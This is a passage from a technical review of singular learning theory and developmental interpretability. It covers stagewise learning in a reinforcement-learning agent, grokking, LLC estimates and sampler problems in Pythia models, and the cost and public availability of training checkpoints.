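The same reasoning may explain why the number of rules matters. Memorising a few rules adds little complexity, so a network may do it straight away, while memorising a huge number may never be worth the added complexity. The experiment is also a good reason to save checkpoints, since someone who examined only the final network could not tell that it had once used a method that worked on new rules.

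### An agent that learns in stages

Most work on stages has involved networks that learn to predict data. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Chris Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards, replacing the loss with regret (the agent's shortfall in reward). They derived and then tested two predictions about ordinary training: regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and the LLC should rise during those drops.

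They tested this with a convolutional network that controlled a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the others. The mouse and cheese have only 14,520 possible arrangements, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

To decide which stage the agent was in, the researchers compared its choices in every arrangement with a small set of simple policies. They counted the agent as being in a stage if its distance from that stage's policy was less than 15% of the maximum. Changing this threshold within a reasonable range made little difference. They then estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each of three stages, in 25 training runs.

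| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation across estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that the LLC tracks stages of learning. The researchers set the stage boundaries using the agent's behaviour, independently of the LLC, and took most of their measurements within stable stages, where the estimator is more trustworthy. However, they chose these training settings because they produced the highest proportion of runs with two transitions. With some other settings, the agent always went straight from the first stage to the third.

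The timing of the transitions also broadly fits the theory. A lower discount factor makes delayed rewards less valuable, so agents lose more by wandering. The theory predicts earlier transitions when the regret gap is larger, and agents with lower discount factors did reach the second stage sooner. But almost any theory of learning would predict that agents abandon a mistake sooner when it loses them more reward, so this is not strong evidence for SLT in particular.

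In the third stage, the LLC gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour stayed nearly the same. The free energy formula allows for this too, because among equally good solutions, simpler ones have lower free energy. Under the theory, the LLC can therefore rise or fall depending on whether performance is improving, so a test of the theory needs to measure both the LLC and performance.

According to the theory, a worse policy can remain the most probable one because it is simpler. Elliott and colleagues use this result to challenge the common assumption about alignment that an agent with an imperfect policy simply needs more training or a better optimiser. The worse policy remains more probable if its LLC is lower by more than *n*/log *n* times its extra regret. With 10,000 trajectories and extra regret of 0.05, for example, an LLC 55 lower would be enough. In one run, if training had stopped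 at the second stage, the mouse would have headed for the corner even though its designers wanted it to find the cheese. The calculation assumes a Bayesian learner, though, and matching *n* to the number of trajectories in a training run is only an analogy.

### Grokking as a move to a simpler solution

In grokking, a network quickly fits its training examples but performs poorly on new ones until much later in training, when its accuracy on them suddenly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* proposes that the network first finds a solution that memorises the examples and then moves to one with a lower LLC that generalises. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so their complexity, which the LLC measures, determines which one a Bayesian learner would prefer.

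Ben Cullen and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 53, where totals wrap around to zero at 53. Each network had 1,024 hidden units and about 163,000 parameters. Averaged over 100 training runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on unseen sums increased sharply. Although they computed the LLC from the training data alone, it closely followed the loss on unseen data.

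This can't be a Bayesian transition caused by more data, because the dataset stays the same size throughout. Cullen and colleagues use SLT to explain which solution is statistically preferable. They attribute the timing of the move to the dynamics of SGD, which they observe but do not explain.

Their mathematical results support the central claim less than their measurements do. The researchers derive one LLC formula for memorising solutions and another for generalising solutions. For the network in this experiment, the first gives at most 27,136 and the second gives 80,896, although the claim predicts a lower LLC for generalising solutions. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and the generalising formula gives a reference value that a trained network may fall below. The evidence for a move to a simpler solution is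 therefore the decline in the estimated LLC. The researchers did confirm that the final LLC grows linearly with the number of hidden units and with the modulus, as the generalising formula predicts.

They also tracked a more familiar measure, the average curvature of the loss. It rose and fell with the LLC until the network had finished grokking. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature increased. A researcher who only wanted to detect this transition could therefore have used curvature. The LLC was more useful for showing that the network continued to simplify afterwards.

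### Does the theory apply to gradient descent?

Experts disagree about how much the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD matters, and the disagreement does not simply divide supporters of SLT from critics.

Joar Skalse, who published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023, does not consider the gap between stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Bayesian sampling a significant problem. He argues that SGD is similar in practice to sampling at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. In the comments, a defender of SLT said they probably thought the gap was bigger than Skalse did. Another commenter, who had studied modular addition, argued that no one could understand why networks sometimes memorise without recognising how different SGD is from Bayesian sampling. Skalse replied that memorising solutions have some posterior probability, so SGD should occasionally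 find them, and asked whether they turn up much more often than the theory predicts.

In the polygon experiment, the same critical points shaped both SGD training and the Bayesian posterior, but the two moved between those points differently. If this is also true of larger networks, SLT could help researchers identify the possible stages of learning but not predict which ones a training run will go through.

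*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies gradient descent with added noise once it has reached solutions with zero loss. These solutions can form regions of different dimensions that meet each other. The noise pulls the parameters towards the more singular regions, where they can move freely in more directions, and the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. This gives a concrete reason why noisy training might drift towards simpler solutions, as it seems to do in grokking. It does not explain the opposing staircases, in which the network becomes more complex while the loss is still falling. The result also concerns exact minimisers of the loss, and the paper leaves open whether something similar holds for approximate ones.

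It also depends on a smoothness condition that came up in Skalse's criticism. He described a landscape in which two valleys cross and the loss has a sharp crease along the bottom of each. A random walk on this landscape would spend most of its time away from the crossing. If the loss is smooth, the ground around the crossing is flatter, and the walk can easily get stuck there. Networks with ReLU neurons do not have perfectly smooth losses, so it is unclear how far results about smooth landscapes apply to them.

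*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the area around each point on the training path as a separate, small Bayesian model. Researchers can then measure the local geometry without assuming that a Bayesian learner would have reached that point. This reasonably justifies estimating LLCs at checkpoints, but it doesn't explain why training moves from one checkpoint to the next, which the free energy argument was meant to do.

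### Is there enough data?

Even for a true Bayesian learner, the free energy formula is only guaranteed to work with enough data. Skalse argued that this makes it less interesting, because classical theory already explains why any well-behaved learner generalises with unlimited data, and the mystery is why neural networks do so well with limited data. SLT's defender replied that it is an empirical question whether the formula works at realistic dataset sizes, and that it had worked surprisingly well in the polygon network. They acknowledged that nobody knew whether it would remain useful for large language models.

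*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* goes further and gives two examples in which its author believes the formula fails:

- **Modular addition.** A different theory, borrowed from the physics of systems with many parts, accurately predicts how a Bayesian network learns this task. In that theory, each neuron's weights behave like a random draw from the same distribution. The free energy depends on the whole distribution and is not controlled by the area around any one singularity.
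- **Approximating a matrix as the product of two smaller ones.** SLT's prediction relies on some of the matrix's "singular values", which measure the strength of its independent components, being exactly zero. In real networks, they tend to shrink gradually. If the *i*-th value is *i* to the power −0.4, the thousandth is still 6% of the first, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between the values that matter and the ones that don't.

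The second example is especially relevant to large models, whose weight matrices often have this gradual pattern. The post still praises several of Timaeus's experiments, but argues that they work for more general reasons, based on links between statistical physics and learning that do not depend on singularities. If that is right, a lab could find LLC curves useful even if it rejects the theory that produced them.

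Skalse also objected that SLT leaves out how a network's parameters translate into functions, which he thinks is the main reason neural networks generalise well. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré replied that the learning coefficient does depend on this translation, as well as on the prior and the true distribution of the data. He added that the expected error of a Bayesian learner approaches the coefficient divided by the number of examples, which is 0.004 for a coefficient of 40 and 10,000 examples. This is a good answer to the claim that SLT has nothing to do with generalisation, but it doesn't explain why neural networks have low coefficients on real-world data.

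None of this is a direct objection to looking for stages. Skalse himself wrote that SLT might explain grokking and other sudden changes well, which would be hard to explain with his preferred approach.

### S-shaped curves and advance predictions

Another complaint about calling these changes "phase transitions" is that the term often means little more than an S-shaped curve. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the term for the moments in training when the estimated LLC jumps.

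An S-shaped curve can easily arise without any switch in the posterior. The toy network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b* produces one when the correct output is six times the input. If both parameters start at 0.01 and follow the gradient of the squared error, their product stays below 0.1 for the first half of the time it takes to reach 5.4, then rises sharply and levels off at 6. The gradient is tiny near the starting point and grows as the parameters move away. The behaviour changes suddenly, but no second solution overtakes a first one as data accumulate.

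A sudden improvement on its own is therefore poor evidence for SLT. The better studies also report results that an S-shaped curve would not guarantee. In the polygon network, the plateaus matched losses that the researchers had calculated for specific solutions. In the mouse experiment, the stages matched recognisably different policies with very different LLCs.

The most precise advance prediction so far is the polygon network's switch from pentagon to hexagon, but that transition occurred in the Bayesian posterior and never under SGD. For ordinary training, Elliott and colleagues predicted the general pattern of falling regret and rising LLC before they ran their tests, although earlier studies had found a similar pattern in other networks. They identified the specific policies by looking at training runs. Hoogland and colleagues likewise identified their language model's stages from the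 LLC curve after the fact. These studies don't show that a training team could use an LLC curve to tell that a specific new behaviour was about to appear.

Intervening in training would be a harder test than explaining a finished run. Wang and Murfet have begun to do this, using the LLC as a target to try to choose which of several equally accurate solutions a small network learns.

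## Results on models with billions of parameters

In its review of 2024, Timaeus said that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main concerns about whether the techniques were practical. Results at that scale would weaken the objection that developmental interpretability has only worked on tiny networks.

Sampling around a trained model takes more memory than training it, but Timaeus found that the usual ways of splitting a model across several chips kept memory use manageable, so anyone who can train a model can also sample around it. A few hundred draws over a handful of chains often gave consistent measurements even for large models, easing the concern that more parameters might require far more draws. Adaptive step sizes also made the results less sensitive to the sampler's settings.

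On size alone, the method was then not far behind sparse autoencoders, a better-known method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that sparse autoencoders had reached billions of parameters by mid-2024. Timaeus acknowledged that it had not established whether its own techniques would scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and even consistent measurements can be wrong. It planned to reach tens of billions in 2025, and possibly hundreds.

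### Compression as a check on the estimates

Urdshals and colleagues checked their LLC estimates for large transformers against a direct measurement of how coarsely they could round a model's parameters before its predictions got much worse.

The two should be related because a model with a low LLC has more room around its parameters, so rounding is less likely to push it out of the good region. Suppose that the possible rounded values form a grid with spacing *h*. In a model with *d* parameters, each cell of the grid has a volume of about *h*^*d*. The region with excess loss below ε has a volume of about ε^λ. If the cell has to be no larger than the region, then

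bits per parameter ≈ (λ/*d*) × log₂(1/ε)

For example, with a tolerance of 1/256, a two-parameter model with an LLC of 1 needs about 8 bits in total. If only the sum of the parameters matters, the LLC is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough. Urdshals and colleagues present this as an informal argument. They also prove a related theorem about sending data by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. For some code of this kind, the extra length over an ideal code grows as λ log *n*, the same complexity penalty as in Bayesian learning.

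They tested the relationship on models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded the parameters to a fixed number of evenly spaced values and clipped extreme parameters at whatever limit kept the loss lowest. They then found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5, and compared that number with the estimated LLC.

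Checkpoints with higher LLCs were harder to compress. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with an R² of at least 0.98. However, the fits left out some checkpoints, and the study didn't use any after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed to have become unstable.

Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave weaker results:

| Method | Relationship with the LLC |
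|---|---|
| Rounding, with the limit set by the largest parameter | Same direction, but further from a straight line |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but compressibility levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each parameter | Mostly as expected |
| Adding the same amount of noise to every parameter | No simple relationship, probably because the parameters change in size during training |
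| Removing attention heads at random, then retraining briefly | Results too irregular to compare |

The exception in the second row is for the largest model, which matters most for the question of scale. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that a tolerance of 0.5 may not suit that model, because its loss curve bends at a much larger increase.

A high R² is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in most of these models the LLC and the precision that the parameters need both rise smoothly during training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. Almost any quantity that rose steadily during training would therefore have fitted well. The evidence would be more convincing if the LLC predicted compressibility better than the training step did, or better than an ordinary measure of curvature.

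The absolute values are harder to believe. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues describe as unrealistic. With an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula implies that the largest model needs less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter. The formula ignores constants and is meant for very small tolerances, so an exact answer was unlikely, but this one is wrong by many orders of magnitude. The step size also varied from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, so comparing LLCs between models is risky. The study supports using the LLC to compare checkpoints of one model, which is what a developmental study needs, but not to measure how complex a large model is.

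### A known mechanism in a billion-parameter model

Compressibility doesn't show what a model has learned, but researchers had connected changes in the LLC to particular components in small transformers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at all 154 published checkpoints. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position in the text separately), for a total of 144 components.

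The task is to predict the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of four types. It has a known solution, since a program can keep a list of the brackets that are still open (a stack) and close the most recent one. Pythia-1B learns the task gradually and only partly. By the end of training, its top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its mistakes are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

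Ji and colleagues first worked out how the model does this without using any geometry. They removed each component's output in turn, then restored components one at a time until the model had recovered 80% of its original preference for the right bracket. Further tests assigned 26 components to a five-stage circuit:

1. Encode the current bracket.
2. Update the stack.
3. Look up which type of bracket has to close.
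4. Convert that type into a closing bracket.
5. Shape the final prediction.

To check the circuit, they erased the stack information from the components that write it, and accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Erasing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model was using the stack.

They then measured the geometry around each component with the Fisher information, a kind of curvature that describes how quickly a model's predictions change when its parameters move slightly in each direction. They compared the predictions after each move with the original checkpoint's predictions instead of the correct answers. This makes every checkpoint an exact minimum, even while its training loss is still falling, which avoids the slope error that can make ordinary LLC estimates negative. But it measures how sensitive the model's current behaviour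 is, rather than how complex a solution the data require.

### Adding up curvature and counting directions

If the loss around a component is exactly quadratic, the LLC estimate depends only on these curvatures:

estimated LLC = ½ × sum over directions of *s*μ / (1 + *s*μ)

Here μ is the curvature in one direction and *s* is *n*β divided by γ, the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint. A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature is much larger than 1/*s*, and almost nothing if it is much smaller. This is why changing the pull gave such different estimates for the shallow valley in the one-parameter example.

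A component with three directions shows how the estimate behaves:

| Curvature | *s* = 100 | *s* = 10,000 | *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.495 |
| Estimated LLC | 0.750 | 1.245 | 1.495 |

In this example, the estimate would level off at 1.5, half the number of constrained directions, as *s* grows. In Pythia-1B, the curvatures formed a continuous range, so the count never levelled off. Between *s* = 10,000 and *s* = 1,000,000, it roughly quadrupled with each tenfold increase in *s*. A component's count is therefore meaningful only if *s* is also given.

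The Fisher trace is simply the sum of the curvatures. If the largest curvature in the example rises from 1 to 10, the trace rises from about 1 to about 10. The estimated LLC at *s* = 100 rises only from 0.750 to 0.754, because that direction already counted almost fully.

### Did the geometry follow the mechanism?

Ji and colleagues compared changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. A component's causal effect is how much the model's predictions shift when the component is missing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of changes had the same ranking, and 0 that they were unrelated. The table gives the median over all 144 components. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the causal effect of the median component, to see how much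 of the agreement is specific to that component.

| Geometric measure | With the component's own causal effect | With the median component's causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions (*s* = 1,000,000) | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace tracked causal effects, with a positive correlation for 97% of components. But a component's trace correlated almost as strongly with the median component's effect as with its own, so most of the agreement came from a trend across the whole model. The correlation was also similar for components inside the circuit (0.56) and outside it (0.49). Someone watching the trace could see that components were becoming more influential, but would have trouble telling which ones were forming the bracket circuit.

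The count was more specific to each component, but its correlation with causal effect was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it, where it was most needed. Ji and colleagues suggest that the components in the circuit grew stronger along directions that were already constrained, as in the example where the curvature rose from 1 to 10. A count can show that new directions have become important, but not that an existing mechanism is getting stronger.

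The best measure was also the simplest, and it needs neither a sampler nor singular learning theory. It measures how much the predictions change when a component's output grows or shrinks slightly. This is close to a small version of removing the component, so its near-perfect correlation with causal effect is not surprising. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relationship with causal effect.

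They also combined weights from different checkpoints to find where changes in the Fisher trace came from. Only 21% of the change came from the component's own weights. Earlier layers, which supply the component's input, accounted for 35%, and most of the rest came from later layers, which use its output. This is a problem for the 2023 agenda's modest hope of tracing a structural change to a subset of the weights, since the geometry around a component can change a lot because of what happens elsewhere in the model.

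These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, the components' ranking by LLC, estimated with a more careful sampler, had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues' most worrying finding for LLC research is that the SGLD sampler, with the usual settings, moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The draws were therefore no longer small variations on the trained model.

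The settings for a single attention head show how this can happen. Each step added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. In a flat direction, the loss does not counteract this noise, and the pull towards the checkpoint was very weak, so the noise adds up to a typical displacement of about 0.06 after 160 steps. An attention head in Pythia-1B has about two million parameters, and most of them can drift at once.

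When Ji and colleagues made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the loss no longer affected the draws, which came from the prior alone. The sampler was then just adding random noise of a fixed size and measuring how much the loss rose. For a quadratic loss, this gives a multiple of the Fisher trace rather than a count of constrained directions.

Counting directions while staying close to the checkpoint requires giving the loss much more weight. Ji and colleagues kept most of their draws within a few hundredths of each weight's typical size. At a radius of 0.025, reaching *s* = 1,000,000 would take a loss weight, *n*β, of 1.6 billion, compared with 1.77 in their SGLD runs. When they tried a more exact sampler, most of its failures came at values of 100,000 or more, so they calculated the large counts from the curvatures without sampling.

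Their SGLD runs were an imperfect test because they used only two short chains for each estimate, and in about 90% of cases the loss was still rising during the draws they kept. They also used a plain sampler, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used adaptive steps and a far stronger pull toward the starting weights, so the finding may not apply to the compression study.

However, the settings of the compression study raise the same concern. Urdshals and colleagues set *n*β to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the draws' average loss was 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. If that is the loss per token, as the paper defines it, the draws typically gave the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability the checkpoint gave it. Yet they treated a loss increase of 0.5 as the limit of acceptable compression, and Ji and colleagues allowed a change of no more than 0.1. Such an estimate may still rank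 checkpoints usefully, but it describes a much wider area than the one the theory is about.

### Does the LLC add anything to ordinary curvature?

Pythia-1B's loss was almost exactly quadratic close to the checkpoint. At a radius of 0.025, the average loss differed by 0.04% from what the Fisher information predicted. At *s* = 10,000, the next correction, from terms in the fourth power of the displacement, changed the LLC estimate by about 0.03%, so curvature alone was enough to calculate the estimate.

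SLT is supposed to be most useful where curvature-based estimates fail. For example, if the excess loss is *w*⁴, the curvature at the minimum is zero and the quadratic formula gives 0, while the true LLC is 1/4. If directions with this kind of loss had contributed much in Pythia-1B, the two estimates should have differed. A lab could reasonably conclude that it can measure curvature with established tools and ignore the theory.

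There are still reasons not to treat the LLC and curvature as the same. The true LLC describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks to zero, so a measurement at a fixed distance can't determine it. Unlike the true LLC, curvature also depends on how researchers scale the parameters. When Ji and colleagues changed the scaling for seven components, the median correlation between each component's old and new Fisher trace histories was only 0.60. The two measures also diverged late in the grokking experiment, though that network was small.

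The SGLD estimates may also contain information that local curvature lacks, because the draws go so far. Ji and colleagues tested how easily they could read the distance to the last unmatched bracket from the model's internal activity. The model learns to represent this distance during training, and the SGLD estimate tended to rise as it did so (with an adjusted correlation of 0.46), while none of the local measures did. But when they compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only about 0.05. The estimate rose over the same broad period as the ability but did not show when the ability improved, which a method for detecting stages of learning needs to do.

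The clearest sign of useful geometry beyond curvature came from pairs of components. Removing two components together can do more or less damage than expected from removing each separately. Ji and colleagues measured how changing one component alters the model's response to another, and compared this with the unexplained part of the joint damage. For pairs in the circuit, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The effect was small but repeatable. The pair measure is a different quantity from the LLC, so this result is not evidence for the LLC itself.

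### How far this is from a frontier model

Researchers have now used these methods on models with billions of parameters. The largest examples that Ji and colleagues list are the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and a nine-billion-parameter reward model, which researchers studied with susceptibilities (measurements of how a component responds to small changes in the data). But a lab could object that the strongest evidence connecting geometry to learned mechanisms comes from small networks, and that the best test at a billion parameters gave mixed results.

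Frontier models are also much larger. Labs rarely publish exact sizes, but a model with 500 billion parameters would be about 72 times the size of the largest Pythia model in the compression study. Timaeus's finding that the number of draws grows slowly with model size is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the draws will stay near the trained model, which was already difficult with one billion parameters.

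Many large models also have a different architecture, a "mixture of experts", in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert processes about 3% of the tokens. If none of a batch's tokens go to a particular expert, all of that expert's parameters appear to be free, even if they are essential for other inputs. A tiny change to the router can also send a token to a different expert and make the loss jump, whereas SLT's main theorems assume that the loss is smooth. The Pythia models use all their parameters for every token, so experiments on them can't measure how serious these problems are.

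Labs also train their models differently from Pythia, which was trained only to predict the next token in a fixed collection of text. They add long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The model's behaviour then determines which data it sees, so there is no fixed dataset on which to measure the loss. Replacing the loss with regret deals with this in principle, but the main test so far was the small mouse-and-cheese experiment. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet explain abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They also treat separate chunks of text as independent examples, which is reasonable for initial training but probably not for long answers to a prompt.

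Outside researchers could investigate some of this, because developers have released the weights of some very large models, including mixtures of experts. Anyone with enough computing power could estimate LLCs for the finished versions. But the developers of the largest models seldom publish the earlier checkpoints that a developmental study needs. Researchers who can only use a model through a chat interface or an API can't change its weights or measure the loss around them. If labs are waiting for developmental results from a frontier training run, they or partners they give access to will have to produce them.

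## The cost of storing and measuring many checkpoints

For a lab that trains its own models, saving and measuring many checkpoints is mostly cheap compared with training, so the expense probably doesn't explain why labs stay away from developmental interpretability. The need for many checkpoints is a much bigger obstacle for outside researchers, who usually have no access to them.

### Storage

A parameter usually takes two bytes, so one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes (TB). Saving 154 checkpoints, as many as each Pythia model has, would take 308 TB. Assuming cloud storage costs $20 per TB per month, the bill would be about $6,200 a month, or $74,000 a year.

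To restart training from a checkpoint, a developer also needs the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If each average takes four bytes, and the developer also keeps a more precise four-byte copy of each parameter, a checkpoint grows to 14 TB. The full set then takes up about 2,160 TB and costs roughly $520,000 a year to store.

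Estimating an LLC doesn't require the optimizer state, but changing the course of training does. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) restarted several models from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training and replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on the tests they used. A lab that wanted to intervene during training, as hoped in the 2023 agenda, would need to save larger checkpoints that include the optimizer state.

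Storing checkpoints can cost far less than training the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. It reports that training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At two bytes per parameter, 154 checkpoints of that model would fill about 10 TB. Storing them for a year would cost less than 0.1% as much as training, or less than 1% at ten times the assumed storage price.

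### Measuring the whole model

Timaeus found that a few hundred draws were often enough. In line with that, running four chains of 200 steps at each of 154 checkpoints takes 123,200 sampler steps. Pythia's training took 143,000 steps, so measuring the checkpoints appears to take nearly as much compute as training the model.

However, the sampler's steps are much smaller. Each step of Pythia's training used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, whereas Urdshals and colleagues used only 32 sequences of that length for each sampling step. The whole study would therefore process about 8 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion in training. Changing the settings changes the bill:

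| Study | Sampling steps | Share of Pythia's training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 154 checkpoints, four chains of 200 steps | 123,200 | 2.7% |
| The same with 100 steps per chain | 61,600 | 1.3% |
| 20 checkpoints, four chains of 200 steps | 16,000 | 0.35% |
| 154 checkpoints, 2,000 steps per chain, with the first 90% discarded | 1,232,000 | 27% |
| 154 checkpoints, four chains of 200 steps, with batches as large as in training | 123,200 | 86% |

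Urdshals and colleagues used 100 steps per chain for models with a billion or more parameters. The long burn-in in the fourth row matches the one Lau and colleagues used in some experiments on smaller networks. Large batches and long burn-ins could make the study compute-intensive even with the same number of checkpoints.

Running times are somewhat less favourable than the token counts. One LLC estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, so 154 estimates would take 539 hours. Biderman and colleagues report that training the model took 33,500 GPU-hours on older A100s. If an H200 does three times as much work per hour as an A100, the measurements would take about 5% as much compute as training. At an assumed $3 per H200 hour, they would cost about $1,600.

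The sampler could probably run more efficiently. It processed about 7.5 million tokens per hour on its H200, while the original training run processed about 9 million per hour on each slower A100.

For a trillion-parameter model, the same 8 billion tokens would require about 5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, using the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. An H100 running at 400 trillion operations per second would take about 34,000 hours, at a cost of $67,000 at $2 per hour. If the sampler ran as inefficiently as it did on Pythia, the cost would be about $310,000. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would cost roughly $125 million, assuming 400 trillion operations per second and $2 per hour for each H100.

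These calculations assume that settings that gave repeatable results on Pythia would give valid results on a much larger model. This is doubtful because Ji and colleagues found sampling problems at one billion parameters. But even if a good estimate took 100 times as many steps, the study would process only about 5% as many tokens as training.

### What could make a study expensive

The sampler's settings also need tuning. Timaeus warned that trying every combination quickly becomes impractical for large models, because the sampler has settings that ordinary training lacks. Testing every combination of five step sizes, four strengths of pull and three temperatures would take 60 estimates at a single checkpoint, 39% as many as the entire 154-checkpoint study. Adaptive step sizes reduce the tuning needed.

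Measuring each component separately would take far more compute. Estimating a refined LLC for each of Pythia-1B's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, with four chains of 100 steps, would process about 580 billion tokens, almost twice as many as were used to train the model. Freezing the other parameters reduces the compute needed for each step, perhaps by half, but the study would still take about as much compute as training the model. A frontier model has many more components, so a lab would have to choose which ones to measure.

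Checking whether the same stages occur in every training run is also expensive. In the small experiments, researchers could repeat training 25 or 100 times. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training Pythia with 25 different random seeds would cost about $10 million, and decided against it. A lab can't repeat a frontier training run many times just for this check.

The number of checkpoints measured is easier to reduce, because researchers can save many and measure only a few. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints from Pythia's training would be about 7,500 steps apart. If the LLC clearly changed between two of them, three more measurements, each near the middle of the remaining gap, would narrow the change down to two neighbouring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. This would take 23 measurements instead of 154, but it could miss a change that reversed itself between two of the original 20.

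Researchers who use other tools on public checkpoints already make similar compromises:

- *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used seven Pythia checkpoints for most of its experiments because evaluating all of them would have taken too much computing power.
- *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, placing more of them early in training.
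- *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 from each model, within the first trillion tokens of training.

### Which developers publish checkpoints

Most open models come with only their final weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that these are not enough for many kinds of research on language model behavior. Some releases leave out even the base model, the version before any training to follow instructions or reason. Ettinger and colleagues give Qwen 3 32B as an example.

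EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, designed Pythia specifically for studying training. It published checkpoints from before training began, from ten steps between 1 and 512, and then from every thousandth step. It also published the exact order of the training data, so researchers can see which data a model had been trained on by each checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues compared Pythia with earlier families of models and found that none had nearly as many checkpoints as Pythia's 154.

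| Family | Largest model | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12 billion parameters | 154 for every model |
| GPT-Neo | 20 billion | At least 30 per model |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | At least 8 per model |
| OPT | 175 billion | Fewer than 10, for three mid-sized models only |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Final model only |

The count for BLOOM may be too high, since *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* found only three partially trained checkpoints for some BLOOM models.

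Newer releases offer more capable models. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B*, the 32-billion-parameter model has public checkpoints from all three stages of its base training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 of the first stage, some of them 1,000 steps apart. If Ai2 kept that spacing throughout, the first stage alone would have about 1,400 checkpoints.

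A model with more checkpoints may still have fewer from early training, when a network may change quickly. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B comes after a billion tokens of training, while Pythia has ten checkpoints from before that point.

Other developers also publish training checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* used two seven-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on ordinary text and the other on more code. Ettinger and colleagues also name Marin and Apertus as releases that let researchers study intermediate stages of training. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest model in the compression study, so outsiders have not yet studied the largest models with public checkpoints.

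Coverage by public checkpoints is less reliable for the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B has only seven public checkpoints, including the final one. For *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, Ai2 could release only the last few because of a technical problem with saving checkpoints. This is a serious gap for safety research because much of a model's behaviour towards users forms during this period.

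### Labs have the checkpoints and outsiders do not

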